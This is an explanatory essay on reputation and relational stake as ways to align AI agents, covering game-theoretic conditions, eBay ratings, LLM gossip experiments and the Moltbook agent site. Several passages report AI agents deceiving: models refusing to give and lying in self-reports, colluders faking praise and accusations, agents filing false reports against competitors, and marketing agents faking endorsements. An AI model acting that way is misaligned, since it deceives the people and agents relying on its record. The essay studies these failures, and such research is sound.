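# Reputation and relational stake as ways to align AI agents with their communities

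## How a reputation and a stake can govern behaviour

An AI agent is an AI system, usually a language model with tools and memory, that takes actions over many steps. It may book travel, write and submit code, or buy services from other agents. Aligning an agent means getting it to act in the interests of the people it affects. Most alignment work changes the agent itself, mainly through training. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) describe measures that change the agent's surroundings instead. They compare changing the agent to giving a driver lessons, and changing its surroundings to installing traffic lights and speed cameras.

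Reputation is an old measure of this outside kind. Nosko and Tadelis (2015) note in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* that economists credit it with sustaining long-distance trade in the Middle Ages and making anonymous online markets possible. The idea for AI is that an agent has a reason to serve those it deals with if it has a public record and could lose its place among them. Most of what is known about when that reason is strong enough comes from game theory and studies of human markets.

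### Reputation, stake and relational stake

Customers of a small-town baker notice whether the loaves are full weight, and they tell one another. This gives the baker a reputation, which is a record or common opinion of past conduct that belongs to an identity and that others use to decide how to treat its holder.

The baker also has a stake, which is whatever a party loses if others find that it has acted badly. Suppose the market hall holds a deposit of 500 euros and keeps it if the baker sells short weight. That stake is money, and any other 500 euros would replace it. The regular customers, the miller who delivers on credit and the yearly order for the school fair are also a stake, but the baker cannot sell them and they are worth nothing in the next town. They are a relational stake, a place in a community that its holder cannot simply sell or move elsewhere. A sanction is a loss that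 the community imposes for bad conduct, whether by keeping the deposit or by no longer buying the bread. The community is the people or agents who bear the effects of a party's conduct and can judge it. For an AI agent, that might be the volunteers who maintain a piece of software, or the other agents in a market.

A reputation gives other people information about someone and gives that person a reason to behave well. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, call it both an "informational device" and a "sanctioning institution". One of their examples is the ride-hailing service Uber, where a low rating may put passengers off a driver, and drivers whose rating falls below the company's threshold can lose their account.

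The two jobs, informing and sanctioning, have different requirements. Information protects customers even if the baker doesn't care what they think, because they can shop elsewhere, but it is useful only as far as past conduct predicts future conduct. That prediction is less certain for an AI agent than for a baker, because the operator (the person or organisation that runs the agent, as distinct from the developer that trained its model) can change the agent's configuration, meaning the model, instructions, tools and memory that together determine how it behaves under a given name. After such a change, the old record may no longer describe how the agent behaves. A sanction requires someone who minds the loss and can change the conduct, and whether an AI agent can do both is disputed.

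### Three routes from a record to an agent's conduct

A record can change what an AI agent does in three ways, each with different requirements. The party that cares about the record doesn't have to be the agent.

On the reasoning route, the agent has information that others will learn what it does, and it works out what it would lose from a bad report before choosing how to act. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), some language models did this in simple games, writing that a generous act now would bring help from strangers later. This route depends on the agent having a goal that future exclusion would set back. In those games, the instructions supplied one by telling each agent to maximise its own long-run payoff.

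On the operator route, the agent may have no information about its record. The operator sees the complaints, loses customers or faces a legal claim, and then corrects the agent or withdraws it. This works only if the record can be traced to an operator who bears the loss. Chan and colleagues call this link identity binding, in which someone authenticates a person or company and then ties that identity to the agent or its actions. They compare it to a car's licence plate. As with a plate, a trusted party can keep the owner's name private and release it if a court case requires it. In November 2025, an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to assess whether these new schemes would work at scale.

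Reputation can govern behaviour through selection, without any agent having to think about its reputation. Training that rewards approval makes approved behaviour more frequent in the model, and a marketplace that expels agents with bad records keeps only the others. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated communities in which agents could report one another for breaking rules, and an agent that the community removed earned nothing afterwards. Removal improves the population as a whole without improving any individual agent. It also depends on accurate records. When a single report was enough for removal, rule-breaking agents filed false reports against competitors, and in two of three settings the community lost its well-behaved members nearly as fast as the others. A mechanism that tracked each agent's reliability over time halved the wrongful removals for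 the same number of rightful ones.

The routes also differ in timing. An agent that reasons about its record, or an operator who thinks ahead, can prevent even a first offence, while selection works only after some offences have occurred.

### When helping pays

Game theorists use the donation game to study how large and how likely the loss must be before good conduct is the better choice. In this game, one party gives up an amount c so that another receives a larger benefit b. Zhu and colleagues use a version in which whoever gives in one round receives in the next, always with a new partner, so nobody can return a favour directly. Only indirect reciprocity can sustain giving in such a game, with members helping strangers who have a reputation for helping others.

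The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a party values the next round compared with the present one. It can represent impatience or the chance that there will be a next round. An agent has a low γ if its operator plans to shut it down on Friday and nothing after Friday counts towards its goal.

Let W be the value of being a member in good standing who is about to receive. This member gets b now, pays c in the next round, gets b in the round after that, and so on:

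W = b − γc + γ²b − γ³c + … = (b − γc)/(1 − γ²)

Now consider a member whose turn it is to give. Helping costs c at once and leads to the position worth W one round later, so it is worth −c + γW in total. Refusing costs nothing at once. With probability q the community sees the refusal and excludes the refuser for good, after which the game is worth zero. With probability 1 − q nobody notices and the refuser carries on as before. Refusing is therefore worth (1 − q)γW, and helping pays if

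c ≤ γqW

The left side is what a refusal saves, and the right side is what it loses on average. If the community sees every refusal, q is 1, and substituting for W gives c(1 − γ²) ≤ γb − γ²c. The γ² terms cancel and leave γ ≥ c/b, the condition that Zhu and colleagues prove for a fully public record.

With b = 3 and c = 1 the numbers come out as follows.

| Discount factor γ | W | Loss from exclusion, γW | Least detection rate q |
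|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11.05 | 9.95 | about 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 3.33 | 1.67 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 2.97 | 0.89 | none is enough |

A patient party behaves well even if the community catches only one refusal in ten. A party with γ below a third will not help however closely the community watches it, because its whole future there is worth less to it than what it saves by refusing one favour.

These figures somewhat overstate the effect of reputation, since they assume that anyone caught refusing once will never be helped again. A better-known threshold from Nowak and Sigmund, which Hu and colleagues cite, is stricter for patient parties. It requires q to exceed c/b, or one third in this example, however much the parties value the future. The thresholds differ because q in Nowak and Sigmund's model is the chance that a partner knows the other's reputation, and it applies anew at each meeting. Someone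 who never helps still receives b from every partner who doesn't know their reputation, and saves c every time. A lasting record that reaches everyone is therefore much more effective than gossip that each new partner may not have heard.

The condition also depends on other assumptions. Members who shun a refuser must not lose reputation for it, so the record has to show whom each member refused. A bare count of refusals would punish the members who shun refusers. There must also be no last round that everyone knows in advance. If there is one, nobody has a reason to help in it, so nobody has a reason to help in the round before, and Zhu and colleagues show that cooperation unravels back to the first round. Even when the condition holds, helping is possible but not certain, because refusing is still the best reply if all members expect refusal from one another.

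The route determines whose c, γ and W are in the inequality. On the reasoning route, they are the agent's, given the goal set by its training and instructions. On the operator route, they are the operator's: c is the extra expense of running a careful agent instead of a careless one, and W is the future business. This can help a good deal, because an operator may look years ahead even when each of its agents lasts only an afternoon. On the selection route, nobody weighs the two sides, and the inequality at most describes which configurations tend to do better.

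In the donation game a refusal always saves the same c, but in markets a good name brings larger jobs and with them larger temptations. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this for AI agents that handle other people's money. An honest agent earns a fee on the business its reputation attracts, while a dishonest one can run off with a larger fraction of that business and start again from a worse position. If the fee is 5 per cent and the agent could keep half of what clients entrust to it, cheating brings 45 euros more than honesty on 100 euros of business and 4,500 more on 10,000, before the cost of starting again. The value of keeping the name also rises as the business grows, so a long record does not by itself make cheating more or less attractive. That depends on how quickly and cheaply a cheat can get back to where it was.

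### The price of a new name

A fresh identity is a new name or account that someone takes to escape a bad record. Suppose a clean name costs F, counting fees, effort and any wait before others treat it as well as the old one. A party that the community has caught can accept exclusion and lose γW, or it can pay F and carry on. It will choose whichever is cheaper, so the most it loses is the smaller of the two, and the condition for helping becomes

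c ≤ q × (the smaller of γW and F)

In the example with γ = 0.9, an excluded agent loses 9.95. But if a new name costs only F = 0.5, an agent still gains by refusing a favour to save 1, even when the community catches every refusal (q = 1). Better detection therefore cannot solve the problem, and a new name has to cost more. If the community catches half of all refusals, F must be at least 2, twice what the agent saves by refusing.

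People can often change their names online with little effort or expense. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) asked how much cooperation can survive when this is possible. In their model, members of a large population meet in random pairs. Two cooperators earn 1 each, and two cheats earn nothing. When a cheat meets a cooperator, the cheat earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1. In every round, a fraction α of the members leave and newcomers replace them. Everyone can look up the history of every name, but nobody can tell a true newcomer from an old cheat with a new name.

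When members cannot change their names, a mild rule is enough: members cheat anyone who broke the rule in the previous round and cooperate with everyone else. The rule fails when new names are free, because an offender can return as a newcomer and be welcomed. Threatening to end all cooperation after any offence works in theory, but a single mistake or vandal would then end cooperation for everyone. A custom of dues, which are an F that the community creates itself, survives both mistakes and malice. Newcomers have to cooperate while established members take advantage of them some or all of the time. After this period, a newcomer has a name worth keeping.

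Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does appreciably better than this when the population is large and mistakes are rare. Members keep an established name only if it is worth sufficiently more than a new one. The least wasteful way to create that difference is to let established members take from new ones, because a transfer destroys less value than mutual cheating does. The average payoff per round is 1 − α/(2 − α), compared with 1 when names are fixed. If a tenth of the members leave each round, the average is about 0.95. Most of the cooperation survives, so Hu and colleagues overstate the theorem when they describe it at one point as a proof that cooperation collapses when pseudonyms are free. The loss over a member's whole stay is about half the value of one cooperative round, but it falls on newcomers, who have done nothing wrong and have the least reason to stay.

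An explicit entry fee would let the community trust newcomers at once, but a fee that deters a rich cheat would shut out a poor but honest member. Friedman and Resnick prefer what they call once-in-a-lifetime identifiers. An intermediary certifies one pseudonym per person for each social arena, using a cryptographic signature that prevents the intermediary from learning which pseudonym it has certified. Members can then commit to a single name while staying anonymous, and the burden on newcomers disappears. The scheme assumes that someone can count people. Anyone can copy software, so AI agents can't be counted in the same way, and the certificate would probably have to attach to the operator.

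### Ratings on eBay

Much of the evidence on how these mechanisms work among people comes from the online marketplace eBay. Buyers rate sellers after each sale, everyone can see the totals, and a seller can re-register at any time with a score of zero. Comparing the prices of well-rated and poorly rated sellers does not isolate the value of a reputation, because experienced sellers also write better listings and may have better goods. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, avoided this problem with an experiment. A postcard dealer with a score above 2,000 and a single negative rating opened seven new accounts and made up 200 matched pairs of lots. The dealer listed one randomly chosen lot from each pair under the old name and the other under a new one, and gave the same service under every name.

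Buyers were willing to pay 8.1 per cent more to the established seller, who also sold 63 per cent of the lots, compared with 56 per cent for the new accounts. The estimate of the price difference is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from just below zero to roughly 18 per cent, and it comes from one dealer in cheap collectibles. If it is right, and leaving the extra sales aside, a seller who takes the money for one lot and sends nothing gains about as much as a good reputation adds over a dozen sales of that size. In a smaller follow-up with 35 pairs, the sanction of one or two negative ratings on a new account made no detectable difference to what buyers would pay.

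The ratings are also almost uniformly good. Nosko and Tadelis found that the average seller in their data had 99.3 per cent positive ratings and the median seller 100 per cent, so a seller with 98 per cent was around the bottom tenth. Of more than 44 million sales in October 2011, 0.39 per cent drew a negative rating, but over 1 per cent led to a formal dispute, which takes far more trouble to file, so many unhappy buyers left no negative rating. Some had reason to keep quiet, because until 2008 sellers could answer a bad rating with one of their own, and a few harassed or even sued their critics.

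A buyer's decision not to leave a rating can also be evidence about the seller. Suppose two sellers each have 99 positive ratings and one negative, the first from 120 sales and the second from 150. Both show a score of 99 per cent, but the share of all sales that earned a positive rating is 82.5 per cent for the first and 66 per cent for the second. When eBay gave sellers who did well on this hidden measure a higher place in the search results of randomly chosen buyers, those buyers were more likely to buy again. The visible ratings are still useful despite being inflated. Simulations in *When and Why Do Buyers Rate in Online Markets?*, a working paper that also uses eBay data, suggest that a seller's record reveals the seller's type after about 100 transactions, or 65 to 70 ratings. For an AI agent, that would mean about 100 transactions under one unchanged configuration.

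### Good conduct, shared interests and approval

A helper can meet the condition c ≤ γqW without caring about anyone. A party that helps for this reason alone will stop when nobody is watching, when it expects to leave, or when it could gain enough by not helping. A party that shares the community's interests behaves differently in those cases. If it counts a third of the other's benefit as its own gain, then with b = 3 and c = 1 it has enough reason to help even when q is zero. The two parties act alike as long as the condition holds, so an observer cannot tell from a spotless record in a well-watched setting which of them earned it.

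Human beings often fall somewhere between acting for economic reward and acting on conscience. Brennan and Pettit (2004), in *Esteem, Identifiability and the Internet*, argue that people want the good opinion of others and that this desire supports social norms, even online, although a pseudonym lets its owner abandon a bad reputation or keep audiences separate. Someone who values esteem for its own sake needs no price premium but, unlike someone who acts on conscience, still needs an audience. Resnick and colleagues thought esteem was an unlikely reward on eBay, but allowed that internalised ethics might produce good conduct there when the economic reward is insufficient.

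An audience's approval also differs from its interests, because approval depends on what people notice and bother to report. Nosko and Tadelis show that a buyer with a bad experience tends to give up on eBay as a whole, which hurts every other seller, but the rating of the seller at fault doesn't reflect that harm. In the social-media setting that Ye and Steinhardt simulated, marketing agents competed for users' votes, some by inventing product claims and faking endorsements. The usual name for this problem is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop measuring what people chose it for once they turn it into a target. All three routes push an agent's conduct towards whatever improves its record. If the baker bulks out the flour with something harmful that nobody can taste, the regulars keep coming and the school fair orders again next year.

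## Language-model agents that gossip about one another

The condition for helping describes parties who weigh what they give up now against what they could lose later. Only experiments can show whether language models do this when all they could lose is other agents' good opinion. Vallinder and Hughes made an early attempt in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), in which models played the donation game and cooperation could spread from one generation of agents to the next, given a favourable start. Their agents had central access to what others had done, and the game had a known last round, so a purely self-interested player had no reason to give. Zhu and colleagues removed both the central access and the known last round.

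### Nine agents and a public log

Zhu and colleagues call their system ALIGN. In the main experiment, nine agents running on the same language model play the donation game. Giving lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the receiver's by 5. Each of the 36 possible pairs meets exactly once in a 36-round run, and each agent has four chances to give and four to receive. Only the two agents in a meeting see what the giver did. The receiver then picks one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism) and writes a short message about the giver in a public log, which all agents can read before their later decisions. Sending a message doesn't directly change anyone's payoff.

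The instructions that set each agent's selfish goal also describe the agent as self-interested, far-sighted and rational, and state the discount factor. They don't tell it to cooperate or track reputations, but they do tell the giver that the receiver will publish a permanent message about the giver's choice, and that future agents may act on such messages. In the main runs, they also explain a standard game-theoretic test for whether an agent would gain by departing from a strategy. The agents therefore started out knowing that reputations exist, and had to work out whether a good one was worth what they would give up for it.

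The experiment covered eight models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and three Chinese developers, with five runs in each condition. In most conditions the experimenters told the agents that the game would go on indefinitely, but stopped it after 36 rounds. In one condition they announced the last round in advance. The table shows the percentage of occasions on which agents gave, with the standard error across runs where it isn't zero.

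| Model | No gossip, γ = 0.99 | Gossip, γ = 0.99 | Gossip, γ = 0.5 | Gossip, γ = 0.1 | Gossip, known last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0 | 100 | 80 ± 5 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 98 ± 2 | 97 ± 1 | 1 ± 1 | 2 ± 1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0 | 73 ± 16 | 65 ± 22 | 52 ± 14 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0 | 69 ± 24 | 36 ± 21 | 4 ± 4 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0 | 94 ± 2 | 90 ± 9 | 27 ± 13 | 0 |
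| GPT-4o mini | 36 ± 8 | 99 ± 1 | 100 | 100 | 96 ± 2 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0 | 94 ± 3 | 1 ± 1 | 24 ± 19 | 54 ± 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 ± 3 | 60 ± 22 | 62 ± 22 | 50 ± 25 | 0 |

Six of the eight models never gave anything without gossip. All eight gave more with it, and five of them gave at least 94 per cent of the time. The results for Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite are much less reliable than they look from the averages, because with so few runs, errors of 22 and 24 points mean that each model cooperated almost fully in some runs and hardly at all in at least one other.

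The models' giving seems to have depended on whether it was in their interest, and not just on a friendly mood created by friendly messages. When the agents knew which round was the last, they could write and read the same kinds of message, but giving was no longer in their interest, and six models gave nothing or almost nothing. Lowering the discount factor, γ, had a similar effect. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 5, giving can be in an agent's interest only if γ is at least 0.2. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner gave 80 per cent of the time at 0.5 and never at 0.1, where it wrote that the likely loss from a damaged reputation was smaller than the unit it would save. A model's written reasons may not be the real causes of its choices, but the choices also changed with the payoffs.

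Small changes in the set-up had large effects on some models. When Zhu and colleagues removed the explanation of the game-theoretic test, DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner still gave every time, but LLaMA 4 Maverick's rate of giving fell from 94 to 58 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's rose from 60 to 91. When they instead removed the agents' memory of their own earlier reflections, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-235B stopped giving altogether. In a variant where both members of a pair choose at the same time whether to help each other, LLaMA 4 Maverick helped only 17 per cent of the time with gossip. The effect of gossip is therefore robust for the two strongest reasoners, DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner and o4-mini, but not for several of the others.

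### Whether reasoning makes agents selfish

Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had found in *Corrupted by Reasoning* that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, become free-riders in public goods games. In these games, each member decides how much to pay into a common pool that benefits everyone. Zhu and colleagues reply that reasoning models are more sensitive to incentives, not less cooperative by nature, and that they cooperate when a reputation makes it worthwhile but hold back when nothing rewards it.

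The best evidence for this reply comes from DeepSeek-V3.1, because the Reasoner and Chat versions in the table are the same model with extended thinking on and off. With thinking on, it gave more often when giving was in its interest (100 against 94 per cent at γ = 0.99) and less often when it wasn't (0 against 27 per cent at γ = 0.1). In the variant where both partners choose at once, the rates were 100 and 68 per cent. At γ = 0.5, however, the thinking version gave slightly less often. The pattern also doesn't hold for every model the paper classes as a reasoner. Kimi-K2 gave half the time at γ = 0.1, where a selfish agent should give nothing, and Qwen3-235B gave only about a third of the time at γ = 0.5, where giving could benefit it.

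If the reply is right, both findings can be true, and a reasoning model that behaves well when agents gossip may not behave well when they don't. GPT-4o mini, by contrast, gave 36 per cent of the time when nobody else would learn of it, and 96 per cent of the time in a game that was about to end. Zhu and colleagues call this over-cooperation irrational, but people who deal with an agent in private might well prefer it. As models get better at reasoning, the reputation system has to produce cooperation that used to come from the models' own habits.

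The eight models all date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have replaced them. Better reasoning should bring newer models closer to the game-theoretic prediction, whether or not it favours cooperation, but that is an extrapolation from two or three models.

### Sellers, buyers and reviews

A second experiment is closer to commerce than the donation game, in which the agents only judge each other's generosity. Six sellers choose whether to make high-quality goods, at a cost of 1, or low-quality goods, at no cost. Six buyers choose between a customised product at a price of 3, a standard one at a price of 1, and buying nothing. A customised product is worth 6 to the buyer if it is well made and 3 if it isn't. A seller therefore earns most by taking an order for customised goods and delivering poor ones, and a wary buyer avoids this by buying the standard product. After each sale the buyer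 can post a public review.

Among agents running on DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner, reviews raised the share of high-quality production from 11 to 99 per cent and the share of customised purchases from 8 to 95 per cent. Sellers' average reward rose from 1.06 to 1.91 and buyers' from 1.06 to 2.93. Sellers running on o4-mini already made high-quality products 82 per cent of the time without reviews. Reviews instead raised buyers' willingness to order customised goods, from 27 to 72 per cent.

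Honest sellers did not always profit from reviews. Kimi-K2 sellers went from making high-quality goods 26 per cent of the time to 99 per cent, but only 38 per cent of purchases were customised, and the sellers earned less than they had without reviews. In a longer game they might have had reason to cut quality again. Generosity in one setting was also a poor guide to a model's conduct in another. GPT-4o mini, the most generous giver, made high-quality goods only 13 per cent of the time under reviews, and its market was no better off than before.

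### Free-riders, colluders and liars

Zhu and colleagues also attacked the system in three ways. The simplest attacker always refused to give and never wrote a message. The other agents criticised it on the log and gave it less and less as the number of meetings grew. It still gained a lot from its early partners, who had no information about its behaviour.

The next attack used two colluders, who gave nothing, praised each other and accused everyone else. With most models the regular agents still finished ahead of the colluders. The regular agents compared the messages on the log with their own experience, so one that had met a colluder could tell that the praise for it was false and distrust whoever wrote it. This is a better defence than the one in Ye and Steinhardt's simulated communities, where a single false report could get a member removed. But an operator with fifty accounts instead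 of two could write most of the log, and few agents would have met enough of those accounts to notice.

Letting the givers speak for themselves did the most damage. In this version the giver also posts an account of its own action, which may be false. Three models that had cooperated fairly well under ordinary gossip now refused most of the time and usually lied about it:

| Model | Gave, ordinary gossip | Gave, with self-reports | Truthful self-reports |
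|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 98 | 94 | 97 |
| GPT-4o mini | 99 | 92 | 91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60 | 71 | 90 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 94 | 73 | 88 |
| Kimi-K2 | 73 | 22 | 49 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 94 | 15 | 15 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69 | 0 | 36 |

An agent running on Qwen3-235B explained its first-round refusal by reasoning that its partner would report it truthfully, but that later partners, with no history to go by, might not know which of the two accounts to believe. This was a mistake even on selfish grounds, because agents that followed this reasoning ended up with lower returns than those in honest groups. Zhu and colleagues take the experiment as a sign that gossip is robust, which the results support for five of the eight models.

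Agents can also send false messages without any plan behind them, adding errors to the record even when they have nothing to gain. In one run, a Qwen3-235B agent received a gift, announced that the giver had refused, and urged others to shun it. In another, a Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite agent warmly thanked a partner for a gift the partner had never given.

### Why a single bit was not enough

Most theories of indirect reciprocity use a simple mark of good or bad instead of written gossip. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 0 or a 1, without telling the agents what the digits meant, cooperation fell from 98 to 20 per cent among o4-mini agents and from 94 to 10 per cent among LLaMA 4 Maverick agents. One o4-mini agent refused to give, reasoning that it couldn't count on a reward if nobody had agreed how to read the signal. Its partner marked the refusal with a 0, as most people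 would have guessed.

Both agents had read the signal the same way, but neither could be sure that the other would. Giving benefits an agent only if later partners recognise a good mark as good. Agents already agree on whether words such as "generous" and "exploits" are good or bad, because every model learned their meaning from the same human language.

In a further test, the instructions stated that 1 meant approval and 0 a warning. Cooperation among o4-mini agents went back up to 99 per cent, and both versions of DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o mini reached 100. The remaining four models still did worse than with written gossip. Qwen3-235B, for example, reached 36 per cent instead of 69, but the standard errors were 14 and 24 points, so that difference could easily be chance, as could the one for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The experiment shows clearly that agents need to agree on what a signal means,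 but it is much weaker evidence that they need full sentences.

Sentences can include the reason for a refusal, an advantage that the experiment does not isolate. This could matter more in larger groups. The agents in these games read the whole log, which would be impossible with thousands of members, and Zhu and colleagues suggest retrieving only the messages about the current partner. But to judge whether that partner was right to refuse somebody, an agent would also need the other party's record, or a message that summarises it.

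### Choosing partners instead of strangers

The ban on repeat meetings makes gossip the only possible source of cooperation, which is useful in an experiment but unusual in real life. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies multi-agent systems (MASs) in which agents may meet again and can choose whom to deal with. In its design, called RepuNet, each of 20 agents keeps an opinion of itself and of every agent it has met or heard about. Each opinion consists of a few sentences and a score from −1 to 1. After a meeting, an agent revises its opinion, decides whether to keep the other agent as a possible partner, and may pass on gossip. An agent that hears gossip can drop a partner because of it. The language model makes all these decisions without a fixed formula.

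Ren and colleagues tested this in a prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary energy-saving programme and an investment game, mostly with GPT-4o mini. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets 5. The table shows the percentage of cooperative choices over the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

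| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93 ± 4 | 85 ± 3 | 98 ± 2 |
| Without gossip | 90 ± 4 | 81 ± 4 | 96 ± 1 |
| Without reputations | 46 ± 21 | 29 ± 7 | 26 ± 34 |
| Without either | 9 ± 7 | 19 ± 6 | 17 ± 8 |

Gossip made almost no difference here. Removing it led to a drop of two to four points, within the margin of error, whereas removing the stored opinions led to a drop of at least 47. An agent that remembers its own dealings and can leave a bad partner doesn't need a third party to tell it about that partner. Cooperators formed tight clusters and the others ended up with few connections. This loss of partners is a relational stake, and it arose without any formal penalty.

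About 90 per cent of the gossip was positive. Praise helps agents find good partners, but a community that relied on such gossip alone would learn little about its worst members. The agents in Zhu and colleagues' experiments criticised refusals more readily, perhaps because their instructions required a message after every meeting and offered five tones, three of them negative.

RepuNet is weaker evidence than ALIGN about selfish agents. Some of its agents started with instructions to put the group's welfare first, so the experiment shows that a reputation system can protect and spread existing cooperation, but not that it can create cooperation among agents who care only about themselves.

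### Learning what a good name is worth

Language models start with a human vocabulary of praise and blame. Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) asked in *The Reciprocity Gradient* whether an agent could learn the value of a reputation without that vocabulary. Their agents are small neural networks that choose how much to give, from 0 to 1, and send a number between 0 and 1 as gossip. In the main experiments, a single learner joins a small population whose members follow fixed rules.

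The difficulty is that the reward for a gift arrives late and by a roundabout route. A larger gift today leads the receiver to send a better report, the report raises the giver's standing, and the better standing leads some other agent to give more later on. The strength of this effect is the product of its links:

change in later gift = (change in report per unit given) × (change in standing per unit of report) × (change in gift per unit of standing)

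With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 5, giving a little more leaves the giver better off if these products, added up over all later partners, exceed 0.2. The full calculation also includes longer routes, in which a changed reputation affects how third parties treat each other. In the experiments, ordinary trial-and-error learning failed to pick this small, delayed signal out of the noise, and the agents settled on giving next to nothing. Lin and colleagues' learner instead models how each of the others behaves, using only what it can observe in public, then calculates the slope of every link and adjusts its own behaviour accordingly.

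In the hardest test, the learner reached 99 per cent of the payoff from full cooperation. When no pair could meet twice, it reached 79 per cent. It still adjusted its gifts to its partners' reputations, but it sent the same gossip every time, which carried no information. Its messages had been useful to it mainly because they influenced agents it would meet again. When meetings are one-off, a selfish agent has little reason to report accurately, or at all. ALIGN avoids this problem by requiring a message after every meeting.

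These percentages measure the learner's own payoff, not the good of the group. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, its partners followed a strict rule for awarding good and bad reputations. The learner found that it could get the highest payoff in the game by cheating partners in good standing, and it learned when that payoff was worth the damage to its own reputation.

### Moltbook

Moltbook is a Reddit-style discussion site on which only AI agents are supposed to post. It opened on 28 January 2026 according to Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), or a day earlier according to *MoltNet* (2026). Meta bought the site on 10 March, and *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026) found no break in activity around that date. Agents can vote posts and comments up or down, and every profile has a running score called karma, so in principle the site has everything a reputation system needs.

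Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, examined Moltbook's first 40 days, covering 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from more than 120,000 agents. Most of these agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that a person installs on a computer. Once its owner adds Moltbook, the agent downloads a checklist from the site, by default every 30 minutes, and carries it out step by step.

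The agents rarely answered one another. Of 1.15 million links from a commenting agent to its target, 3.3 per cent were reciprocated. Other studies give different figures because they count different things. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) found 1.0 per cent when it counted only comments made directly on another agent's post, and treats its daily figures as lower bounds because its data cut off long threads. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) found 19.7 per cent when it counted replies to anything an agent had written. All three figures are below the 22 to 60 per cent that Zerhoudi and colleagues cite for human platforms. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) compared Moltbook directly with Reddit and found that agents on Moltbook mostly broadcast to many others, while Reddit users more often exchange ideas in both directions.

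The agents also rarely downvoted anything. About 99.1 per cent of posts had no downvotes, and only 1,084 comments had any. Posts received 19,340 downvotes and 3.16 million upvotes, so downvotes made up about 0.6 per cent of the votes, compared with the usual 10 to 20 per cent on Reddit. There was plenty to object to, since the site's own filters marked a tenth of all posts as spam, and some agents posted passwords and access keys.

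Agents with more karma did tend to get more attention. Among those with more than 1,000 points, 95.8 per cent of posts drew a response, and the average post had 132 comments. An agent's karma predicted whether its posts would draw a response better than any other feature that Zerhoudi and colleagues tested, including post length. But it is hard to say that karma caused the attention, because the karma may have come from upvotes on popular posts. Agents with negative karma also averaged 63 comments per post, well above the norm for the site, because provocative posts drew many automatic replies.

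Karma was also an unreliable sign of past contributions. The agent with the most karma had 235,000 points but only four posts, although no post in the data had more than about 7,900 upvotes. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that the top scores came from outside the normal voting. Karma had almost no correlation with activity (0.05).

The checklist seems to explain this. Its steps included reading the feed and perhaps commenting, so agents commented, with a median delay of 55 seconds. The advice to upvote good posts had no effect until the site made it an explicit step. The site's owners, rather than the agents' opinions of one another, restrained the agents. When the owners set firm limits on what new agents could do in their first 24 hours, the average number of first-day actions immediately fell by 88 per cent. Li found that four closely coordinated accounts had been producing 32 per cent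 of all comments, and that their share fell to 0.5 per cent after the platform intervened.

On Moltbook, every factor on the right of the condition c ≤ γqW was close to zero. The chance q that anyone would record bad conduct was tiny, since nobody voted against it. The value W of a good standing was small, because the agents had no goal that karma would advance and kept no memory between sessions. The factor γ was small because few agents stayed on the site. Among those with at least five actions, 92.7 per cent had stopped before the last two days of the study. ALIGN's instructions supplied the missing conditions by giving agents a selfish goal, showing each of them a log and requiring a verdict after every meeting. Moltbook doesn't refute the laboratory results, but it shows that voting buttons alone will not lead agents to build a working reputation system.

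### How much of Moltbook was human

It is also unclear how many posts the agents wrote on their own initiative. For a time, a security flaw let anyone post under any agent's name. Li tried to use timing to separate human from automatic activity, reasoning that an agent following its scheduler should post at a steady rhythm and that a person prompting it to post will disturb that rhythm. For each author, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their mean. Of the 9,838 authors with at least five posts, Li classes 15.3 per cent as autonomous (a ratio below 0.5) and 54.8 per cent as human-influenced (a ratio above 1). The rest fell in between.

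The security flaw forced the site offline for about 44 hours, and owners then had to reconnect their agents by hand. Authors with irregular timing made up 87.7 per cent of those who posted in the first six hours after it came back, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. Li takes this as confirmation that people were behind the irregular accounts, but the owners of those accounts may simply have been paying closer attention that day.

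Irregular timing is poor evidence of a human author. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 busiest accounts still active at the end of their study were irregular. One had performed 58,995 actions, typically 0.012 seconds apart, which no person could do. Unlike Li's measure, theirs includes comments, so the two results don't directly conflict. *Autoreflection* (2026) lists several ordinary reasons an agent might act off schedule, such as a reply to a mention, a retry after an error or a laptop that shuts down.

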